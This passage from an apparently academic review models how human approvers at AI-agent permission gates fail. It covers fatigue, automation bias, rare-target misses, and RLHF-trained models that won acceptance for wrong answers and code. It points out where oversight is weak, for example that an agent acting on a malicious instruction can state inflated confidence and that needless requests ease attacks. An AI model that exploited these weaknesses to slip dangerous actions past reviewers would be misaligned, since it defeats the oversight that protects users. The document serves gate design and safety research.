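| Expected value if the agent acts without asking | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| Expected value if it asks this approver | 0.52 | 8.93 |
| Expected value if it asks a perfect approver | 0.90 | 9.00 |

The agent is equally confident in both cases, and the approver is the same person. Asking about the file is worse than not asking, because the approver blocks so many wanted deletions, but asking about the branches captures nearly all of the benefit of a perfect approver. Under this model, a gate should hold high-stakes actions for approval and let the rest proceed, even if the user's time is ignored.

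### Same α, different harm

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that neither the logistic human nor the normally distributed belief is realistic. They replace the curve with two numbers: the probability that the human decides correctly when the action is good, and the same probability when it is bad. These are 1 − β and 1 − α, so their human is the label-flipping approver. If good actions are worth *G* on average and bad ones cost *L*, the expected value of asking is

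(1 − *p*)(1 − β)*G* − *p*α*L*

Their result has the advantage of working for any belief about *U*, and they present it as covering any pattern of human error too. That second claim seems too strong. Multiplying α by the average loss is correct only if the approver misses serious and trivial dangers equally often, and in the logistic model the miss rate varies with how serious the danger is.

The difference can be large. Suppose nine dangerous actions in ten are of the scratch-file kind (−1) and one is of the shared-branch kind (−10), with τ = 2 as before. The logistic approver's average α is 34%. Compare it with a label-flipping approver whose α is 34% for everything:

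| 50 steps, 2% of proposals dangerous | Fixed α of 34% | Logistic approver |
|---|---|---|
| At least one dangerous action runs | 29% | 29% |
| At least one serious one runs | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| Expected loss per dangerous proposal | 0.65 | 0.35 |

An experiment that reported only α could not distinguish these two approvers, even though one lets serious actions through about fifty times as often as the other. Anyone who measures α should therefore break it down by severity.

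### Where the two models go wrong

A fixed error rate is the same for the first request and the five-hundredth, so a simulation that uses one will include the benefit of asking about more actions but leave out the effect of tiring the approver. Maisano and colleagues leave inspectors with varying error rates to future work. A fixed rate also applies to only one set of cases. In the earlier results from Bhardwaj and colleagues, α for the same automated checks went from zero to 23.3% when the defects changed.

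Error rates also differ between people. Suppose half of all users catch every dangerous action and half catch none. The average α is 0.5, for which the formula gives a 40% chance of harm over 50 steps. The true average is 32%, because the chance is 64% for the careless users and zero for the careful ones. Using a single rate therefore overstates the average risk and hides the fact that only the careless users face it. Drawing a separate α for each simulated user easily fixes this.

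The logistic model also makes the approver reject nearly half of all actions that matter little either way, whereas Anthropic reports that users accept more than 90% of permission prompts. For the approver to accept a routine command 95% of the time, that command would have to be worth about 3τ. Because the curve is symmetric, the approver would then accept a harmful action worth about −3τ only 5% of the time, a figure that nothing in the data supports. A researcher can separate the two rates by adding a constant to *U* for the approver's general readiness to say yes, but must then estimate another parameter.

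The most serious assumption is that the approver knows the stakes. In the off-switch game, the human knows *U* exactly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention uncertainty about the robot's plans only as a possible extension. Users at an approval gate see a command or a button label. In Irshad and colleagues' disguised transfer, a user who relies on the "Save draft" label expects a small convenience and misses the large loss.

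The model can handle this if each action has a true value, based on what it does, and an apparent value, based on how it looks on the screen. The approver decides using the apparent value, and the simulation scores the harm using the true one. Suppose a tenth of the shared-branch deletions look like a minor tidy-up worth +1. At τ = 2 the approver accepts 62% of these disguised deletions, and α for serious actions rises from 0.7% to 6.8%, nearly all of it from them. A more careful approver, with τ = 1, accepts 73% of them, because that approver responds more reliably to what is on the screen, even when it is misleading.

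## Approvers who tire as requests accumulate

Approval fatigue is a fall in the approver's catch rate as requests accumulate. Every request uses some of the approver's attention. If attention runs down over a session, a gate that sends more actions for approval also gets less reliable decisions. α then depends on how many requests the approver has already seen, and that number depends on the gate. In a simulation that includes fatigue, holding every action can stop fewer dangerous ones than holding only some of them, which can't happen with a fixed error rate.

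### The vigilance decrement

Most of the evidence that attention declines over time predates AI agents. In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which a clock hand moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump that the observer had to report. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the decline he found, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Over a two-hour watch, detections dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth published his results in 1948.

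In signal detection theory, detections can fall for two reasons. The observer may have lost sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell dangerous from safe, or the observer's criterion may have changed, which is how much suspicion they need before rejecting something.

Suppose each request arouses some level of suspicion in the approver. The levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe requests and on 2 for dangerous ones, so d′ is 2.

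| Approver | d′ | Rejects above | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Tired, less suspicious | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Tired, less able to tell | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The two tired approvers have the same catch rate, and only β distinguishes them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about vigilance research in general, which has relied heavily on detection rates.

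The evidence suggests a stricter criterion more than a loss of sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, one study that fitted detailed response curves found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and more lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. At an approval gate, both would make the approver accept more actions, whether safe or unsafe. The approver would mistakenly reject fewer safe actions, so the agent would finish more tasks while the gate became less safe, and the user might well think things were improving.

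Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decrement, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for it. Some theories hold that the task uses up a limited mental resource, others that people's attention drifts because the task is dull or something else seems more worthwhile. If the cause is a depleted resource, the remedy is fewer requests or more rest, but if it is drifting attention, a designer might keep approvers alert without cutting requests. Two studies that Lupiáñez and colleagues discuss found smaller declines when people were more motivated and interested. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that telling people how they were doing also helped.

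It is uncertain how well these findings apply to approving an agent's actions. Mackworth's observers watched for long stretches with nothing to report, while an approver has to answer every request. Approvers can also usually take their time over each request, and control over the pace improves performance in vigilance tasks. The stakes may matter too. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people reading mammograms whose sensitivity didn't fall over time. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decline comes from forcing people to keep watch in artificial conditions, and reply that drivers of automated cars and military observers show similar declines. The familiar curve also describes groups, and individuals often don't follow it. This research gives good reason to expect some decline in an approver, but it doesn't establish how many requests it takes for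 the decline to start or how far the catch rate falls.

### Fatigue and workload in learning to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system decides, case by case, whether a model or a human expert should answer. Most of these systems assume that the expert's accuracy never changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with a fatigue curve. Its method, FALCON, keeps a count, ρ, of the cases the expert has handled so far. The count stays the same when the model takes a case.

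The expert's accuracy *w* first rises during a warm-up and then falls:

*w*(ρ) = *w*₀ + (*w*_peak − *w*₀)(ρ/ρ₁)² up to ρ₁ cases

*w*(ρ) = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + e^(*k*(ρ − ρ₂))) after that

Here *w*₀ is the starting accuracy, *w*_peak the highest accuracy and *w*_base the level a tired expert approaches. The warm-up ends at ρ₁, the fall is steepest at ρ₂, and *k* sets how sudden the fall is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, the expert starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, is still at 98% after 50, and drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. The expert doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh, as if after a night's sleep.

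FALCON is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which cases to send to this expert, and it must keep the expert's share of the work between two limits. Because its input includes the running count, it can save the expert for hard cases and stop asking once the expert becomes unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four image datasets and averaged its accuracy over every split of the work between expert and model. FALCON scored 74.0% on a dataset with 100 categories, against 71.0% for the best rival method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three.

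Another of their results is more relevant to approval gates. When the simulated expert tired, sharing the work was better than giving the expert all or none of it, but sharing had no clear advantage when the expert stayed above 80% throughout.

A tired expert in FALCON picks one of the wrong answers at random. If the only answers were accept and reject, this would raise both α and β, as a loss of sensitivity would. The vigilance studies suggest that tired approvers mostly accept, so a model of an approval gate should probably apply FALCON's fatigue curve to α alone.

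*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) handles workload more simply, by capping it. Its method, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts among a model and nine simulated analysts. Each analyst has a maximum number of cases per batch (a day's work, for example), because a monthly limit could still leave an analyst overloaded on a single day. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then searches for the assignment with the best expected result within the caps.

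DeCCaF also weights the two kinds of error differently. In the main setting, approving a fraudulent bank account counts about 17.5 times as much as turning away an honest applicant. Across six settings, DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat the main rival method in five of them, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning alerts at random.

The simulated analysts make more mistakes on some alerts than on others, but they don't become more error-prone as they review more cases in a day. DeCCaF therefore works within a workload cap but provides no basis for setting it. A fatigue curve could provide one. A cap also works better for a team than for one person supervising an agent, because a team can send the next alert to a colleague once an analyst reaches the cap. If a lone user reaches it, the agent has to wait, go ahead unreviewed or ask a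 model.

### A gate with a tiring reviewer

Turan combines the two ideas in a simulation of an approval gate and credits both to the earlier work. The 125 coding actions are deliberately difficult. The right decision is unclear for 54 of them, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Another 23 are disguised or hostile, and 16 look alarming, though 12 of those 16 are harmless. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous.

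A set of rules, helped by a small language model for the unclear cases, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The gate holds any action whose score reaches a threshold and lets the rest run. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate. A cost table gives the price of each outcome:

| Label | Gate lets it run | Gate holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
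| Block | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, letting one blocked-type action run counts as much as asking 50 needless questions. The policy with the lowest total penalty holds nearly everything, because the scores separate safe and dangerous actions so poorly that catching every dangerous one means holding almost every safe one too. Holding all 125 actions gives an average penalty of 0.58 per action, compared with 14.5 with no gate.

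But the right-hand column assumes that the reviewer then decides correctly. In a separate part of the simulation, the reviewer's catch rate on the ℓth request is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before tiring. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With *C* = 25:

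| Request number | Catch rate *r* | α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 45 | 60% | 40% |
| 65 and later | 20% | 80% |

Turan then varied the threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that ran, with or without review.

| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that run at the best rate | Dangerous actions that run when the gate holds everything |
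|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, the safest gate lets some actions run without asking the reviewer. If the 57% in the middle row applies equally to both kinds of dangerous action, holding everything costs about 8.7 per action at the prices above, instead of 0.58. Holding nearly everything, the best policy according to the cost table, is therefore safe only if the reviewer never tires.

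The word "dangerous" is too strong for many of the 52 actions labelled as needing approval. A person should look at them, but a careful person would presumably accept a good number. Because the simulation counts every acceptance as a failure, its percentages are best used to compare gates and would be misleading as estimates of how much harm gets through.

### Why holding more can stop less

The published percentages give approximate counts for *C* = 25. At the 64% rate, the gate holds 80 actions, about 75 of them dangerous. About 8 other dangerous actions run without review and the reviewer wrongly accepts about 27 of those held, so about 35 dangerous actions run in total. If the gate also holds the remaining 45 actions, no dangerous action skips review, but the reviewer wrongly accepts about 47. Most of the 45 extra requests are safe, and answering them uses up attention the reviewer needed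 for the dangerous ones.

A short calculation gives the exact condition. Suppose the dangerous actions are evenly mixed among the requests. Let π be the share of held actions that are dangerous, *r̄* the reviewer's average catch rate over the session, and *r* the catch rate at the end of it. Adding one more request, which is dangerous with probability *m*, changes the expected number of catches by approximately

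*m r̄* − π(*r̄* − *r*)

The first term is the chance of catching something new. The second is the loss from pushing other requests later in the session, when the reviewer is more tired. The extra request reduces the number of catches if

*m*/π < 1 − *r*/*r̄*

The left side is how dangerous the added request is compared with the average request the gate already holds. The right side is how far the reviewer has fallen below their own average. At *C* = 25 with every action held, *r* is 20% and *r̄* is about 48%, so the right side is 0.59. Adding a request less than 59% as dangerous as the average makes the gate less safe.

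Fatigue alone therefore doesn't make the curve turn over. The risk score must also be able to rank actions, though Turan describes the turn as a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue. If the score were useless, the next action would be as dangerous as the average one, *m*/π would equal 1, and every extra request would add some catches however tired the reviewer was. A better score makes the remaining actions safer, so the designer has more reason not to send them for review. Needless requests also make a gate easier for an attacker to defeat.

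The order of the actions matters too. If the dangerous actions were evenly spread, holding everything at *C* = 25 would let through 52% instead of 57%. The most likely reason is that safe actions tend to come earlier in the list, so the reviewer is already tired when the dangerous ones arrive. This ordering may account for about five points of the 15-point penalty for holding everything, and shuffling the list before each run would remove its effect.

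### When the turn disappears

Turan acknowledges that the shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption and that no real reviewer starts out perfect. The table below compares other reviewers on three gates, which hold 80, 90 or all 125 of the actions. The published results imply that the first two gates hold about 75 and 79 dangerous actions. In these calculations, the dangerous actions are spread evenly and *C* = 25 wherever a capacity applies.

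| Reviewer | 80 held | 90 held | All 125 held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 42% | 43% | 52% |
| Starts at 60%, falls to 20% | 66% | 66% | 69% |
| Starts at 30%, falls to 20% | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| Starts at 100%, falls only to 70% | 26% | 23% | 22% |
| One break halfway, full recovery | 15% | 14% | 23% |
| Three evenly spaced breaks, full recovery | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Three evenly spaced breaks, half recovery | 13% | 11% | 21% |

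(Each figure is the share of dangerous actions that run.)

The turn is shallower when the reviewer starts out less reliable, and it is gone by a starting catch rate of 30%, where holding every action for review does best by a fraction of a point. This happens only because the tired catch rate stays at 20%, so a reviewer who starts lower has less to lose. If poor judgment instead multiplied the whole curve by 0.7, catches would shrink by the same factor at every escalation rate, and the best rate wouldn't change. The turn therefore depends on the share of the reviewer's original ability that is lost to fatigue. A mediocre reviewer who loses most of that ability should get fewer requests, while an excellent one who loses a quarter can review everything.

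Breaks can remove the turn if they are frequent and restorative enough. A single break halfway through the session makes every gate much safer, but holding everything is still the worst choice. With three breaks that restore the reviewer completely, holding everything is easily the best choice. If each break undoes only half of the accumulated load, the selective gates are better again. Studies cited by Hemmerich and colleagues found that rest restores vigilance at least partly, so either full or half recovery could be the right assumption.

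Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated experts with an earlier study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings in a row. This doesn't necessarily contradict the mammogram study in which sensitivity held steady, because detections can also fall when the criterion changes. If approvers decline as these radiologists did, in a straight line that levels off at 66%, the three gates let through 34%, 31% and 29% of the dangerous actions. Holding every action is best, and there is no point at which holding more actions lets more dangerous ones through.

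Danger is also much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set where two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a selective gate holds 50 actions that include 8 of the 10. (These figures are invented.)

| Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 | 50 held | All 1,000 held |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who never errs | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Original curve, *C* = 25 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
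| Radiologists' curve | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Holding everything loses most of the protection if reviewers tire as badly as the original curve assumes. If they tire like the radiologists, it stops slightly more but adds 950 requests. To choose safely between these gates, a designer has to measure how the catch rate of actual approvers changes over a session. Radiologists are trained specialists with a patient's health at stake, so the ordinary user of a coding agent may well tire faster and could also start with a lower catch rate.

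Both simulations treat every request as equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Reading a long script tires a person more than approving a one-line change. A gate that cuts the number of requests but keeps only the hardest ones will save less attention than these models predict.

### Whose label counts

All of these error rates depend on labels that came from one person. Turan also had a language model review the requests in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strictly compliance-minded), which agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (0.71 on a similar scale for pairs), but the pragmatic one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The majority verdict of the three matched Turan's own label 74% of the time.

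Disagreement on this scale can look like fatigue. Someone with the pragmatic reviewer's standards who read every request carefully and never tired would accept exactly the 87 actions they consider safe. The cautious reviewer considers only 45 safe, so by the cautious reviewer's labels this person would accept at least 42 of the 80 dangerous actions, an α of at least 53%. That is close to the 57% that the tiring reviewer lets through at *C* = 25 when the gate holds everything, even though this person would have made no careless mistakes.

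Neither rest nor a shorter queue would help this second reviewer. An experimenter can distinguish fatigue from a difference in standards by checking when the errors occur. Fatigue produces more errors late in a session, while a difference in standards produces them from the first request. This works only if the experimenter shuffles the requests so that the contested actions don't all come at the end. A language model played all three reviewers, so the 0.52 is at best a rough guide to how much people would disagree. Turan proposes repeating the measurement with human reviewers.

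## Approvers who defer to the agent

An approver's errors may depend much more on the agent than on how many requests came before. The user at an approval gate usually didn't write the command under review, and it looks like the obvious next step. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's proposal instead of checking it oneself. An approver prone to it can miss a dangerous action even on the first request of the day.

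A rough comparison of two studies suggests that radiologists' accuracy depends more on whether an AI suggestion is right than on fatigue. In the study mentioned earlier, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell by 12 percentage points over 100 mammograms in a row. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct grade 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps of 60 and 37 points are at least three times the drop in the fatigue study, although the two studies measured different things and a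 real product would hopefully err less often than 12 times in 40.

### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. Accepting a dangerous deletion because the agent proposed it is a commission error and counts towards α. The user makes an omission error if the gate never holds the deletion and they don't notice it scrolling past.

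*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended responses. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and said how to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were.

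Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). At another six events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. They deferred to the aid this often even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

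Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The published averages imply that the aid prevented about 11 errors on the 88 ordinary events and added about 6 on the 12 where it failed. Relying on it was a good policy if all errors were equally harmful, but the students would have been better off without it if an error on one of those 12 events had done twice as much damage as an error on an ordinary event. At an approval gate, accepting a dangerous action can easily be more than twice as bad as rejecting a safe one.

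The students could also check the aid by glancing at a gauge. Checking a long script takes much more work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

### Complacency and missing feedback

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of such experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of an automated system, usually because it has been reliable. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affects both novices and experts, and practice doesn't eliminate it. It is worse when a system's reliability is constant than when it varies. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their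 attention.

People who use coding agents are likely to meet these conditions. They often delegate a task so that they can do something else, and a good agent gives them a long run of harmless proposals. A complacent approver may never look at the evidence that would reveal a dangerous proposal, so a better display may not help.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether approvers could learn when to distrust an agent. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answers. Depending on the condition, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how much influence the model still had.

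When participants learned after each conversation whether they were right, a consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors.

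Approvers seldom get feedback on their decisions. If they reject an action, they don't find out what it would have done. If they accept a harmful one, the damage may stay hidden for weeks. A simulated approver who defers should therefore probably trust the agent from the start and keep trusting it until something visibly breaks.

### Physicians with wrong advice

Some of the most direct trials with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

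Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, a difference of 18 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 37 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

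These figures don't isolate deference, because the comparison group had correct advice. A physician who spotted a planted error and relied on their own judgment could still do worse than a colleague who had a good recommendation. To tell whether wrong advice does harm or just fails to help, researchers need to compare it with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison, in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong advice than with none.

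*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence against deference. In this real-world trial, a classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's report from the notes of those who didn't, so the physicians apparently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the analysis did not test whether they would have caught a serious error.

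### A model of confidence and acceptance

The simplest way to put deference into a simulation is to make acceptance a logistic function of the agent's stated confidence, with separate intercepts for safe and dangerous actions:

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*a* + *b*(*c* − 0.9)]))

Here *c* is the agent's stated probability that the action is safe, and *b* is how strongly the approver responds to it. The intercept *a* is higher for safe actions than for dangerous ones, and the gap reflects how well the approver can distinguish them using the evidence. If *b* is zero, the approver ignores the agent's confidence, and if the two intercepts are equal, that confidence is the only information the approver can use to distinguish the actions.

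Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, *b* is 10, and the intercepts are 2.20 for safe actions and −0.85 for dangerous ones. An agent that states 90% confidence for every action leaves the approver's α at 30% and β at 10%. That confidence is right on average, but it doesn't help the approver tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

An overconfident agent states 99% confidence for the same 1,000 actions. This adds 0.9 to the bracketed term in the exponent for every action, which raises α to 51%.

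A calibrated agent's stated confidence matches the share of actions that are safe. Suppose it states 95% for 800 of the actions, 40 of which are dangerous, and 70% for the other 200, 60 of which are dangerous. The approver accepts 41% of the dangerous actions in the 95% group but only 5% in the 70% group, so α falls to 20%.

| Stated confidence | α | β | Dangerous actions that run | Safe actions rejected |
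|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everything | 30% | 10% | 30 | 90 |
| 99% for everything | 51% | 4% | 51 | 39 |
| 95% or 70%, calibrated | 20% | 12% | 20 | 111 |

The overconfident agent also gets more of its safe work approved, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would prefer it.

Calibration on ordinary work doesn't protect against an agent that has picked up a malicious instruction. If the agent states 99% confidence for the dangerous actions, α is 51% however well calibrated it is on the rest. The value of 10 for *b* is a guess unless a researcher estimates it by showing people the same action with randomly chosen confidence levels.

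A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, supports the idea behind the calibrated case. Seventy-two physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families, so the trial provides better evidence for case-by-case warnings than for the value of an agent's own honesty. It also can't separate the effects of the rating and the benchmark figure.

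Explanations can convey confidence too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. It was 41.9% when people saw the model's reasoning and 43.6% when they saw a summary. Of the formats tested, explanations that covered both the merits and the flaws of an answer had the lowest rate. False trust differs from α because it also depends on how many answers are wrong. If none were wrong, false trust would be zero even for someone who accepted every answer.

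### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

So far the agent's confidence has been a fixed trait, but training can change it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without an experiment, that raters reward confident answers and penalize admissions of doubt, so the training pushes models to sound confident.

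Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that these people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

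| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate. The evaluators weren't making less effort, since they spent at least as long on outputs from after training as on those from before. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of, even when it was wrong.

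For a while this was the best evidence that ordinary training makes models persuasive without making them right. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), that the code had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. When they switched to a newer model and fixed these problems in one of the two story setups, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. They found milder truncation in the programming task but did not rerun it.

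Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either, so the acceptance rates still describe how people responded to the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They question whether normal training produces such models, and consider the general risk plausible but the reported effects inflated. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language, such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims. This result supports the general risk, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers people accept. For simulations, the rise of 18 to 24 points is best used as a stress test for an agent that has learned to win approval for work it can't do correctly.

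### Rare danger and the best criterion

Deferring to the agent can be reasonable. Signal detection theory, used earlier to describe tired approvers, also gives the best criterion for an approver with a given sensitivity (d′).

With the same bell curves as before, now centered on 0 and d′, a suspicion level of *x* is e^(d′(*x* − d′/2)) times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a safe one. The approver should reject when the expected cost of accepting is higher than that of rejecting, and this happens above the criterion

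*k* = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*_reject/*C*_accept ]

where *C*_reject is the cost of a false reject and *C*_accept the cost of a false accept. Rare danger raises *k*, so the approver needs more suspicion before rejecting. Costly misses lower it. For an approver with d′ = 2:

| Situation | Best criterion | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of requests dangerous, equal costs | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
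| 1% dangerous, equal costs | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% dangerous, a miss 100 times as costly | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| The same, but the approver bears a tenth of the cost of a miss | 2.1 | 56% | 1.6% |

The approver has the same ability in every row. In the second row, the best possible approver misses nine in ten dangerous actions. Over 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, that approver makes about 9.5 errors. Keeping the criterion at 1.0 would lead to about 159 errors, nearly all of them needless rejections. Accepting everything unread leads to 10 errors, so rubber-stamping is rational under these assumptions because careful reading prevents only half an error.

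If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless rejection, that almost exactly offsets the 99-to-1 odds against danger, and the criterion returns to 1.0. But the approver's own criterion depends on how much of that harm they bear. An employee who approves an agent's work on customer records loses time over every needless rejection, while much of the damage from a leak falls on the customers. If the employee bears only a tenth of the harm from a miss, the criterion that is best for them lets through 56% of the dangerous actions. Their apparent carelessness may then be a reasonable response to the wrong incentives, which telling them to pay more attention won't change.

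Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots using automation in simulated flights. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the correlation may exist because careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

### The prevalence effect

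People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) established this in the laboratory with simulated baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

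Specialists also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, so half of the cases they saw showed cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in daily practice and 12% in the special session.

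If d′ stayed the same, the radiologists' criterion rose by about 0.65 when cancer was rare, meaning they became less suspicious. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion would have risen by more than 2 if a missed cancer and a false alarm were equally bad. The radiologists' much smaller shift makes an α of 90% look too pessimistic for conscientious approvers. Still, an experiment in which half of the requests are dangerous, like the one by Hossain and colleagues, probably understates α in daily use.

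People can be much worse at catching very rare dangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The lower rate may better describe an approver whose agent attempts something destructive once in a thousand actions.

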